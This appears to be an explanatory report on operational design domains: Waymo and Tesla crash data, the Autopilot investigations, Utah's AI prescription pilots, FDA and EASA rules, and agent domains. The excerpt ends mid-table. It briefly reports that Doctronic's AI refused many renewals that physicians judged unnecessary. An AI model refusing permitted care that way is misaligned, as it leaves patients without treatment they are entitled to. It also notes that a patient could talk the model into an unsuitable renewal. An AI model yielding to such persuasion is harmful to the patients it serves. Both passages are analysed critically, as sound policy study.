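The benchmarks remove some of the advantage of easier conditions, since they leave out freeways and, in Waymo's case, match locations. Speed is harder to account for, and slower crashes hurt fewer people. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with about a fifth of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues accept that the limited environment could explain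 some of the difference, but they couldn't say how much because they had no data on mileage by speed limit.

Weather probably also helps Waymo in this comparison. When it suspends service for a storm, its record leaves out some of the most dangerous hours, while the human figures include everyone who drove through the rain. The benefit may be small, because wet roads accounted for only 5% of the human crashes. Darkness has the opposite effect. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones, and Waymo's researchers have found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for this. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes two newer peer-reviewed Waymo studies of how time and place affect crash risk.

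Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A map can show a car where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights are, which may have helped to cut single-vehicle crashes by 85% in the IIHS study. Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than the human rate, although this figure is based on only two crashes. Most of that reduction must come from watching the road and reacting in time, because a map can't show that the car in front has just braked.

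A small fleet limits the total harm if something goes wrong and lets the company give each car more attention from support staff, but it doesn't make each mile safer in any obvious way. Remote assistance can fall behind, as it did in the December 2025 power cut, so a crash rate measured on a few thousand cars may not hold for a much larger fleet. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that current data weren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

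A fixed domain doesn't guarantee a good safety record either. Cruise also had a licensed domain in San Francisco, but Chen and Shladover found that it had more crashes per mile there than Waymo. Both samples were small, at about 0.75 million miles for Cruise and one million for Waymo, and the companies drove in different places and at different times. Even so, the difference suggests that safety within similar domains depends heavily on the quality of the driving system.

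Changes to the domain are the most promising source of evidence. Each time Waymo adds a district or a road type, researchers could compare its crash rate there with the rate in its older territory, over the same months and with the same software. IIHS has made a rough version of this comparison over time. In 2017 it found a 64% reduction for the Google project that became Waymo, and in 2026 it found a 68% reduction for Waymo. IIHS interprets this as a sign that safety has not declined as the domain has grown. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different methods and Google's cars still had people at the wheel.

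Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, which would be a harder test and are where its cars drove into construction zones in 2026. The company says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles to include them. Its September update also covered only five metropolitan areas, though Waymo had opened its service to the public in Houston and Dallas by then. Data from these newer places should eventually show whether the earlier results transfer.

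Engineers could also isolate the effect of the domain directly by running the same software, in simulation or with a test driver on board, on roads and in weather that the domain excludes. Withholding the detailed map on familiar streets would show how much the map contributes. To measure the effects of speed and weather, researchers would need mileage for both robotaxis and human drivers, broken down by speed limit, hour and road condition. The monthly mileage reports that IIHS wants would let researchers compare old and new territory for every company, but they wouldn't include those details.

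## What happened when a declared domain was not enforced?

The best-documented case is Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla described the system's domain in the owner's manual, but its software let drivers use Autopilot on almost any road with clear lane markings. By 2024 NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role. Some Autopilot crashes happened on the kind of road the manual recommended, so enforcing the domain would have prevented only part of the harm.

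### A limit in the manual and a limit in the software

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a level 2 system, so a human has to watch the road throughout.

Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways that have no cross traffic and that drivers enter and leave by ramps. It ruled out city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, and bad weather with poor visibility, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Many divided highways do not qualify, because side roads and driveways join them and trucks turn across them.

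NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes "hard" constraints, which the software imposes, from "soft" ones, which Tesla gives as cautions in the manual or on the screen. Under the hard constraints, Autopilot wouldn't start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt, and it slowed the car to a stop if the driver ignored every warning to hold the wheel. The restriction to certain roads was soft, and it appeared in a ten-page section with 16 warnings and four cautions.

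The car already had the information it needed to enforce that restriction. It used GPS and commercial map data to classify roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred". On a non-preferred road, the software capped Autopilot at 5 mph over the speed limit but let the driver keep using the system.

### Four crashes

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. Autopilot didn't detect the truck, and the driver didn't brake. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It had displayed a warning seven times, and each time the driver responded before the second chime.

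In March 2018, a Model X was following another car on US 101 in Mountain View, California. Where an exit lane split off to the left, the lane markings had worn away, and Autosteer steered into the wedge of pavement between the two roads. About two seconds later, there was no longer a car ahead, and the cruise control began accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph. The driver had almost six seconds to react but neither braked nor steered, and died of the injuries.

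The NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone was the most likely distraction. It also found that the driver would probably have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had hit 11 days earlier.

The third fatal crash closely resembled the first. In Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway in front of a Model 3 doing 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The driver had switched on Autosteer less than ten seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, Autopilot's first hands-off warning would have come after about 25 seconds.

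The NTSB also investigated a crash in Culver City, California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine.

| Crash | Road | Did the road type fit Tesla's stated domain? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williston, May 2016 | Divided highway with cross traffic | No | Driver died |
| Culver City, January 2018 | Freeway carpool lane | Yes | No reported injuries |
| Mountain View, March 2018 | Freeway | Yes, but the lane markings were worn | Driver died |
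| Delray Beach, March 2019 | Divided highway with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles | No | Driver died |

A block based on road type would have kept Autosteer off in Williston and Delray Beach but would have made no difference in Culver City. Keeping it off in Mountain View would have required the car to detect the worn lane markings.

### The NTSB's recommendation and Tesla's reply

In September 2017, after investigating the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to keep level 2 systems within the conditions those systems were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that carmakers had done so. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo described steps that the NTSB found acceptable, but Tesla didn't formally respond.

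During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that under SAE's standard, domain limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

Tesla was wrong about the standard, since SAE's definition of an operational design domain covers level 2 systems too. Its point about responsibility is stronger, because at level 2 a human is still driving, and carmakers don't usually stop people from using ordinary cruise control on unsuitable roads.

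The NTSB answered that people are bad at supervising automation. Studies going back to the 1990s have found that people become complacent when a system works reliably for long periods, so a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will stop watching the road. The NTSB argued that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to stay attentive and to judge where to use Autopilot. The agency had asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, and the company's lawyer replied that Tesla had no data analysis of user habits.

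NHTSA also declined to act on the recommendation, saying it had no plans to develop a way of checking the safeguards and would use its enforcement powers if it found a defect. Its first Autopilot investigation had closed in January 2017 without finding one. The NTSB later named NHTSA's failure to develop a check as a contributing cause of the Delray Beach crash, along with Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system.

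In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company hadn't responded after four years, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

### NHTSA's crash count

NHTSA had opened a second investigation that August, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023. It set aside 489 because there was too little evidence, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation.

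In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 145, the car ran off the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the driver appeared to have turned off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. All 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, were in the first group.

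NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long drivers had to react in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure it. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Many of the drivers who crashed had been passing Autopilot's checks for hands on the wheel.

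One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, more than seven years after the crash in Williston. A Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway.

These figures don't show how often cars using Autopilot crash. Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device went off, which NHTSA estimates happens in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Most other carmakers relied on customers to report crashes, so they probably heard about even fewer. NHTSA therefore based its case for a defect on the pattern of avoidable crashes and a comparison of the systems' designs, not on the number of reports from each company. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on how drivers could use the system.

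### The 2023 recall

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, seven years and seven months after the Williston crash. The recall covered every Tesla model sold in the US with any version of Autopilot. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

The same document states that Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when it works with a separate feature for city streets. The remedy, however, didn't confine Autosteer to those highways. Tesla sent out a software update with more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to turn the feature on and off, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update also added checks for drivers "using the feature outside controlled access highways", so drivers could still use Autosteer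 outside its domain, but with closer supervision.

The update reached almost every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the total at 2,007,492 by January 2026, or about 99%.

It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the recall was adequate, including whether it dealt with use in environments Tesla hadn't designed the system for. The agency had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

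When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in the Florida Keys and bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A road with a stop sign isn't a controlled-access highway, so the car was outside the domain that Tesla described.

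In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in November 2026. The company argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

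Outside groups have also taken sides. A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to the summary of its brief in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to at most three times the compensation, about $129 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026).

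If the verdict stands, it will give carmakers a financial reason to enforce their own limits even where no regulator requires it. But a jury award comes years after the crash and doesn't set rules for which roads a level 2 system may use.

### Carmakers that built in the limit

General Motors' Super Cruise is also a level 2 system, but drivers can turn it on only on highways that GM has mapped in advance. The NTSB noted that the 2018 Cadillac CT6 also monitored the driver, using a small infrared camera on the steering column to track head position.

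Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a level 3 system that lets the driver look away from the road, has much tighter limits. When California approved it in 2023, it could operate only on certain freeways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph, which in practice limited it to traffic jams. It could not operate in heavy rain, fog or construction zones.

Enforcing a limit makes a system less useful. The Williston driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes on two roads, neither of which had limited access. If Tesla had enforced the limits in its manual, the driver couldn't have used Autosteer for any of that time. A driver whose commute has no suitable freeway can't use such a system to get to work. GM also has to survey roads and keep its maps current. The effect of the limits on GM's and Mercedes's sales is harder to determine, because people choose a car for many reasons.

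It is also hard to show how much the limits improved safety, because gaps in crash reporting prevent a fair count of crashes for both Tesla and its rivals. NHTSA's comparison supports the view that other companies designed their systems more cautiously, but it doesn't give a crash rate for any of them.

### How Tesla limits its robotaxis

Tesla now runs a robotaxi service that depends on an enforced domain. The service started with the Model Y, and in September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Nobody inside a Cybercab can take over, so Tesla can't leave the choice of road to a driver as it did with Autopilot.

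Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by November 2026 Tesla's robotaxis were carrying riders within geofenced areas of eight cities in Texas and Florida. The Cybercab ran only in Austin and Dallas. Tesla can enlarge its service areas more quickly in Texas and Florida because they have fewer regulatory obstacles. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars still have supervising drivers because of California's rules.

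Tesla expands its robotaxi service by area, hours and type of car. In August it enlarged its Dallas area to 81 square miles, according to *टेस्ला की साइबरकैब का बढ़ा दायरा* (2026) in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Its Model Y robotaxis there have run around the clock with no one in the driver's seat since 11 November, according to *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) on Teslarati, a site that follows the company closely.

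Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has given different explanations for the limits on where the Cybercab operates. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026), he said there was "no fundamental reason" for keeping it to Austin, where Tesla had launched it because it had some cars there. But UA.News' *Tesla to roll out Cybercab in Dallas next month*, summarising a TechCrunch report, reports that he said both regulation and the software's abilities were holding back a wider launch.

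Hours after the Austin launch, NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 Cybercabs. The agency is examining how Tesla, which certifies its own vehicles, decided that a car with no pedals or mirrors meets the federal standards. The audit covers the car's equipment, not where it may drive. The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation of the standards would allow such a car. Zoox had withdrawn a similar certification after an investigation and later obtained an exemption.

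Tesla has also begun inviting people to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription. Teslarati reports that Tesla plans the first deliveries for December, in the five Texas cities where its robotaxis run. An owner can't drive a Cybercab, so if it reaches a road it can't handle, the software will have to deal with the problem or stop the car. Selling the car only in certain cities doesn't enforce a domain, because an owner can move or ask for a long trip.

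### How much of the harm came from the missing limit?

NHTSA's published tables sort the crashes by how they happened and don't show how many were on roads outside Autopilot's domain. We therefore can't tell from them how many would have been prevented by blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

Road type is also only one part of the domain. NHTSA found that some of the drivers who ran off slippery roads had used the system in conditions where Tesla advised against it. A map can identify a highway with side roads but not a slippery surface. Even if a carmaker had strictly enforced the road type, in many of those 145 crashes the driver would still have had to judge whether conditions were suitable for the system.

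Driver inattention contributed to all four crashes the NTSB investigated, and better monitoring might have helped in some of them. The software in the Mountain View car allowed up to three minutes with no hands on the wheel in some highway conditions. UN rules used in Europe require a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars there met those rules.

Faster warnings wouldn't have been enough in Delray Beach, though, because the driver's hands were off the wheel for only 7.7 seconds, too short a time to trigger even the European warning. Checking for hands is also a poor way to tell whether someone is looking at the road. An eye-tracking camera could have warned the driver sooner, and blocking Autosteer on that type of road would have prevented the driver from turning it on.

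The evidence that misleading marketing contributed to crashes is weaker. NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control, whereas other companies use words like "assist" or "team". It said the name "may lead drivers to believe" that the system is more capable than it is, but it didn't measure how many drivers believed this. The Delray Beach driver had researched Teslas for several years and, according to his wife, was vigilant when using Autopilot with her in the car. Misleading marketing could still have contributed to other crashes, including the one in the Florida Keys. Software that blocked Autopilot outside its declared domain would work whatever drivers believed about the name.

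Tesla's strongest argument against such a block is that Autopilot might prevent more crashes than it causes, even on roads outside its domain. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla said that attentive drivers using Autopilot "are safer than those operating without assistance", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB*. That may be true, but the claim leaves out Autopilot drivers who stop paying attention. A fair test would compare crash rates with and without Autopilot on the same types of road, counting all drivers. The NTSB noted in 2020 that Tesla had collected a large data set that could show how and where people used the system.

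## Is any AI outside driving already licensed for a bounded domain?

Yes, some AI is already licensed for bounded domains, mostly in medicine. Utah lets a few companies' AI renew or issue prescriptions from fixed lists of drugs, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorises medical software for a stated use. The European Union's aviation regulator has borrowed the operational design domain for machine-learning components, though so far mainly in guidance on how to get approval.

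### Utah's acne prescriber

Nolla Health, a start-up that began in Norway, launched a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its app costs $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends a pharmacy the prescription, which carries a physician's name although no physician writes it.

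The AI can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). It may not prescribe pills, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists "hard stops", where the system must refuse the patient or refer them to a physician. These cover patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason not to take the drug.

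The app can estimate severity from the photographs, but it has to ask whether the patient is pregnant, so the hard stop for pregnancy fails if the patient doesn't know or doesn't say.

In Utah, the policy office and the state's licensing division sign an agreement in which the division promises not to enforce certain rules, such as the one requiring a licensed prescriber, against one company for one service. The state hasn't given the software a medical licence. Anything outside that service is subject to ordinary enforcement, and patients can still sue. The state can end an agreement at any time for any reason, so a company has much less security than it would with a California deployment permit.

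### Prescription renewals

Utah signed its first agreement on AI prescription renewals in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that runs an online health chatbot. The service opened in January 2026. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The service covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances and injections.

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. The software then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It must refer the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient asks for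 a person. A pharmacist who receives a renewal can also refer it.

Both pilots relax human review in stages, much as California's permits first allow a company to remove the test driver from the car and then to charge for rides.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
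| 2 | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review every prescription weekly, after it goes out, for the next 400 patients |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Doctronic was originally due to leave the first stage after 250 patients. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the company still needs the office's approval to advance. A good record with allergy tablets therefore doesn't count as evidence about blood thinners. California, by contrast, doesn't require any minimum share of test miles to be driven in the new part of a domain.

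Nolla can advance only if its reviewing physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI misses no hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Meeting the second condition is weak evidence of a low miss rate when few patients qualify for a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it caught all 50 such patients among 500, the upper limit would be about 6%.

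After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription in advance. California's DMV can similarly order a company to put test drivers back in its cars.

### What the renewal pilot has found

Doctronic's first five months of results are based on a small sample reviewed by its own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

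Under a test like Nolla's, with a 95% threshold, the 91% figure would fail and the 97% figure would pass. If reviewers use a second opinion only for cases where the first physician disagreed, it can raise the score but not lower it. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah interprets the results as showing that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other.

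At that 3% rate, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither physician would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. A 10% sample would contain about two of those, so the last stage might miss the rest. Some of the 22 would only have needed another question before approval, but nobody would ask it. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, objected in a letter to the office that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

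The AI was also often too cautious. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals were unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state has to agree to any change in the list of drugs, but the company has a lot of control over how readily the AI sends a patient to a physician. Similarly, driving software determines whether a stretch of missing lane markings counts as leaving the domain.

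After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

### What the software can't see

Limits based on the patient's condition are harder to enforce, because the national dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected but not a recent kidney test, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that these gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

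The office considered requiring access to each patient's full health record but decided against it. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the requirement would have shut out many of the people the service was meant to help. According to the memo, human prescribers often lack the full record too. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many drugs using only the pharmacy's own file. Instead of requiring the record, the office chose to have Doctronic recommend that patients share their records or book a free video visit, and to have it log the reason when they decline.

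The office proposed tighter conditions for riskier drugs. For example, before renewing a blood thinner, the AI should ask about unusual bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and send the request to a physician if the patient reports any of them. The office also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a painkiller ingredient. Clinicians recruited by the state had reviewed the list before launch and left both drugs on it.

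Stopping is usually safer for this software than for a robotaxi, which can block an ambulance. But a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may be in danger. Refusing a prescription is a good equivalent of the minimal risk condition for acne, but not for many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, so the service depends on a physician picking up the case in time.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs clinical judgement and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal, a safeguard that applies only during the first stage (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The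 board has since set up a working group with the office, and a physician it chose will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### Intended use in medical-device law

It is unclear whether these products also need federal permission. States license clinicians, while the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that some experts think Doctronic has crossed into FDA territory, and that the company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission. The FDA declined to comment, saying the issue was outside its purview, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

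For products that are clearly devices, the FDA's main limit is the intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says the device is for. The indications for use specify the disease and the patients the device is meant for. Under the most common route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which requires the same intended use. The European equivalent is the intended purpose, which also comes from the manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising. As with a car's domain, the company writes the limit and the authority judges the evidence for it.

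In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes without needing a clinician to interpret them. The authorisation was limited to one model of camera and to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of this eye disease. The result is either to see an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months, and IDx-DR gives no result if the images are too poor. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly flagged about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it.

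The poor-image check works like a car that detects fog and stops. The other limits are weaker, because American law generally leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device on patients outside its stated use. A doctor could photograph a 19-year-old, for example. The intended use does bind the manufacturer, which can't market the device for teenagers without new evidence. Tesla's manual put a similar kind of limit on Autosteer, but Tesla drivers, unlike doctors, aren't trained intermediaries with a professional licence at stake.

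### Updates approved in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new FDA review. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned changes when it first applies, and if the FDA accepts the plan, it can make those changes later without another review.

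In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for changing the AI software in a medical device include a description of the specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. The device's intended use must stay the same throughout.

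Suppose a company sells software that helps dermatologists assess moles from photographs taken with one phone model. Its plan could let it release versions retrained on more images or adapted to other phones, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test images doesn't fall below a stated level. The company would need a new review to offer the software directly to patients.

Under the plan, the FDA does its work at the start, and afterwards the company checks each update itself, keeps records that inspectors can ask for, and reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider settled them at the first assessment.

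Neither California's driving permits nor Utah's agreement with Doctronic has an equivalent. California requires an amended permit for a new road type but not for new driving software. Utah's agreement lets Doctronic keep improving its model, including by training on clinical outcomes, and does not return the company to the first stage when the model changes. The agreement rate that qualified the company for lighter review could therefore come from a version no longer in use. Device law also covers more of the training process than car law does, since the FDA reviews the retraining method before it accepts the plan.

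### Aviation's version of the domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, adapted SAE's definition of the operational design domain in its guidance on machine learning. The March 2024 edition uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works, and keeps "operational design domain" for the conditions for the machine-learning component inside it.

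Separating the system's domain from the component's is useful because a component has much less information than the aircraft does. For example, a neural network might find the runway in camera images to help a pilot land. The system's domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways. The network's domain would also need to specify the distance and angle to the runway and the brightness and blur of the image. A dirty lens could take the network outside its domain while the aircraft is still inside the system's domain.

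EASA then uses the domain to judge the training data. An applicant must show that its data sets are complete and representative of the domain's parameters, including the rare values. The guidance defines an edge case as a situation that is rare on one parameter, and a corner case as one that is rare on at least two. EASA also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain. At the lower levels of automation that the guidance covers, the pilot remains in charge and can fly without the component.

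Car regulators don't make this link between domain and data, so aviation goes further than the driving rules from which it took the term. But aviation's task is also easier, because the guidance assumes a model that the company freezes before approval and excludes models that keep learning in service. The guidance describes a way to obtain approval and doesn't itself license any product. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

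### Does a narrow product keep the model's wider abilities?

The answer depends on what the product contains and where the limit is set. Nolla said in a press release (Nolla Health, 2025) that it builds proprietary models. If its app contains only a model that grades skin and a table of eight medicines, it may have little ability beyond its permitted use for a limit to contain. IDx-DR is similarly narrow.

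Some cleared devices are already built on broader models. In early 2025 the medical-imaging company Aidoc obtained FDA clearance for software that flags rib fractures. The software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The clearance covers only the fracture alert, so Aidoc needs further clearance to sell alerts for anything else the model could find in a scan.

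Doctronic is the closest of these products to a general-purpose system. Its software holds an open conversation, and Utah requires it to tell patients that they are talking to generative AI. The agreement expressly excludes the company's main service, a chatbot for almost any health question. The company can therefore offer a wide system and a bounded one on separate pages, and the bounded one is limited in what it can send to a pharmacy.

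That boundary can be very strong for the choice of drug. If ordinary software checks each renewal against the approved list, it doesn't matter how much the model knows about opioids or whether a patient persuades it to prescribe one. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office said hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

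A drug list doesn't control what happens in the conversation. A patient could talk the model into renewing a listed drug that is wrong for them, and the request would pass the list check. The model could also give bad advice without prescribing anything. Doctronic's safety plan provides for correcting interactions that "deviate from this specific use case" and uses a second language model to review every conversation. Because the second model is also probabilistic, this check is weaker than the list.

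Utah's office has adopted a similar distinction for future applicants. A company that wants its AI to write new prescriptions must show "deterministic, rules-based guardrails" that limit it to low-risk drugs. The rule applies to the product and not the underlying model, whereas the EU's AI Act also places duties on suppliers of general-purpose models.

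## What would a domain for a general-purpose AI agent have to specify?

A domain for a general-purpose AI agent would have to specify the agent's tasks, the tools, data and accounts it may use, the people and organisations it may deal with, how much money and time it may spend, and when it must stop or hand over to a person. Companies can write most of this down for an agent with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, and ordinary software can enforce much of it. Researchers have proposed several formats for more general agents, but they have not found a reliable way to fill them in for an agent that accepts any task its user gives it.

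### Khlaaf's proposal

Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending the operational design domain from cars to AI systems in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits that was reissued as a preprint in June 2026.

Engineers assess risk by listing the hazards, meaning the conditions in which a system could cause harm, and estimating how severe and how likely each one is. The hazards depend on what people use the system for. An invented fact does little damage in a short story but could do a lot in a prescription. A general model has so many possible uses that Khlaaf called the evaluation of its risk "intractable" without a defined operating envelope.

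Khlaaf drew a comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than "generic" vehicles for every purpose. Evaluators can therefore assess a general model's intended uses without first testing it on every conceivable task. They should assess each use separately, because the same risk can have different causes and consequences in different settings.

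The comparison is a good argument for separate assessments, but it doesn't show how to limit use. An aircraft's physical design restricts what its owner can do with it, whereas a language model can switch from writing advertisements to giving legal advice without any change to the software.

Khlaaf divided the domain of an AI system into five categories. One example in the paper is an image classifier that misses skin cancer on darker skin because its training data didn't represent those patients properly.

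| Category | What it covers | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
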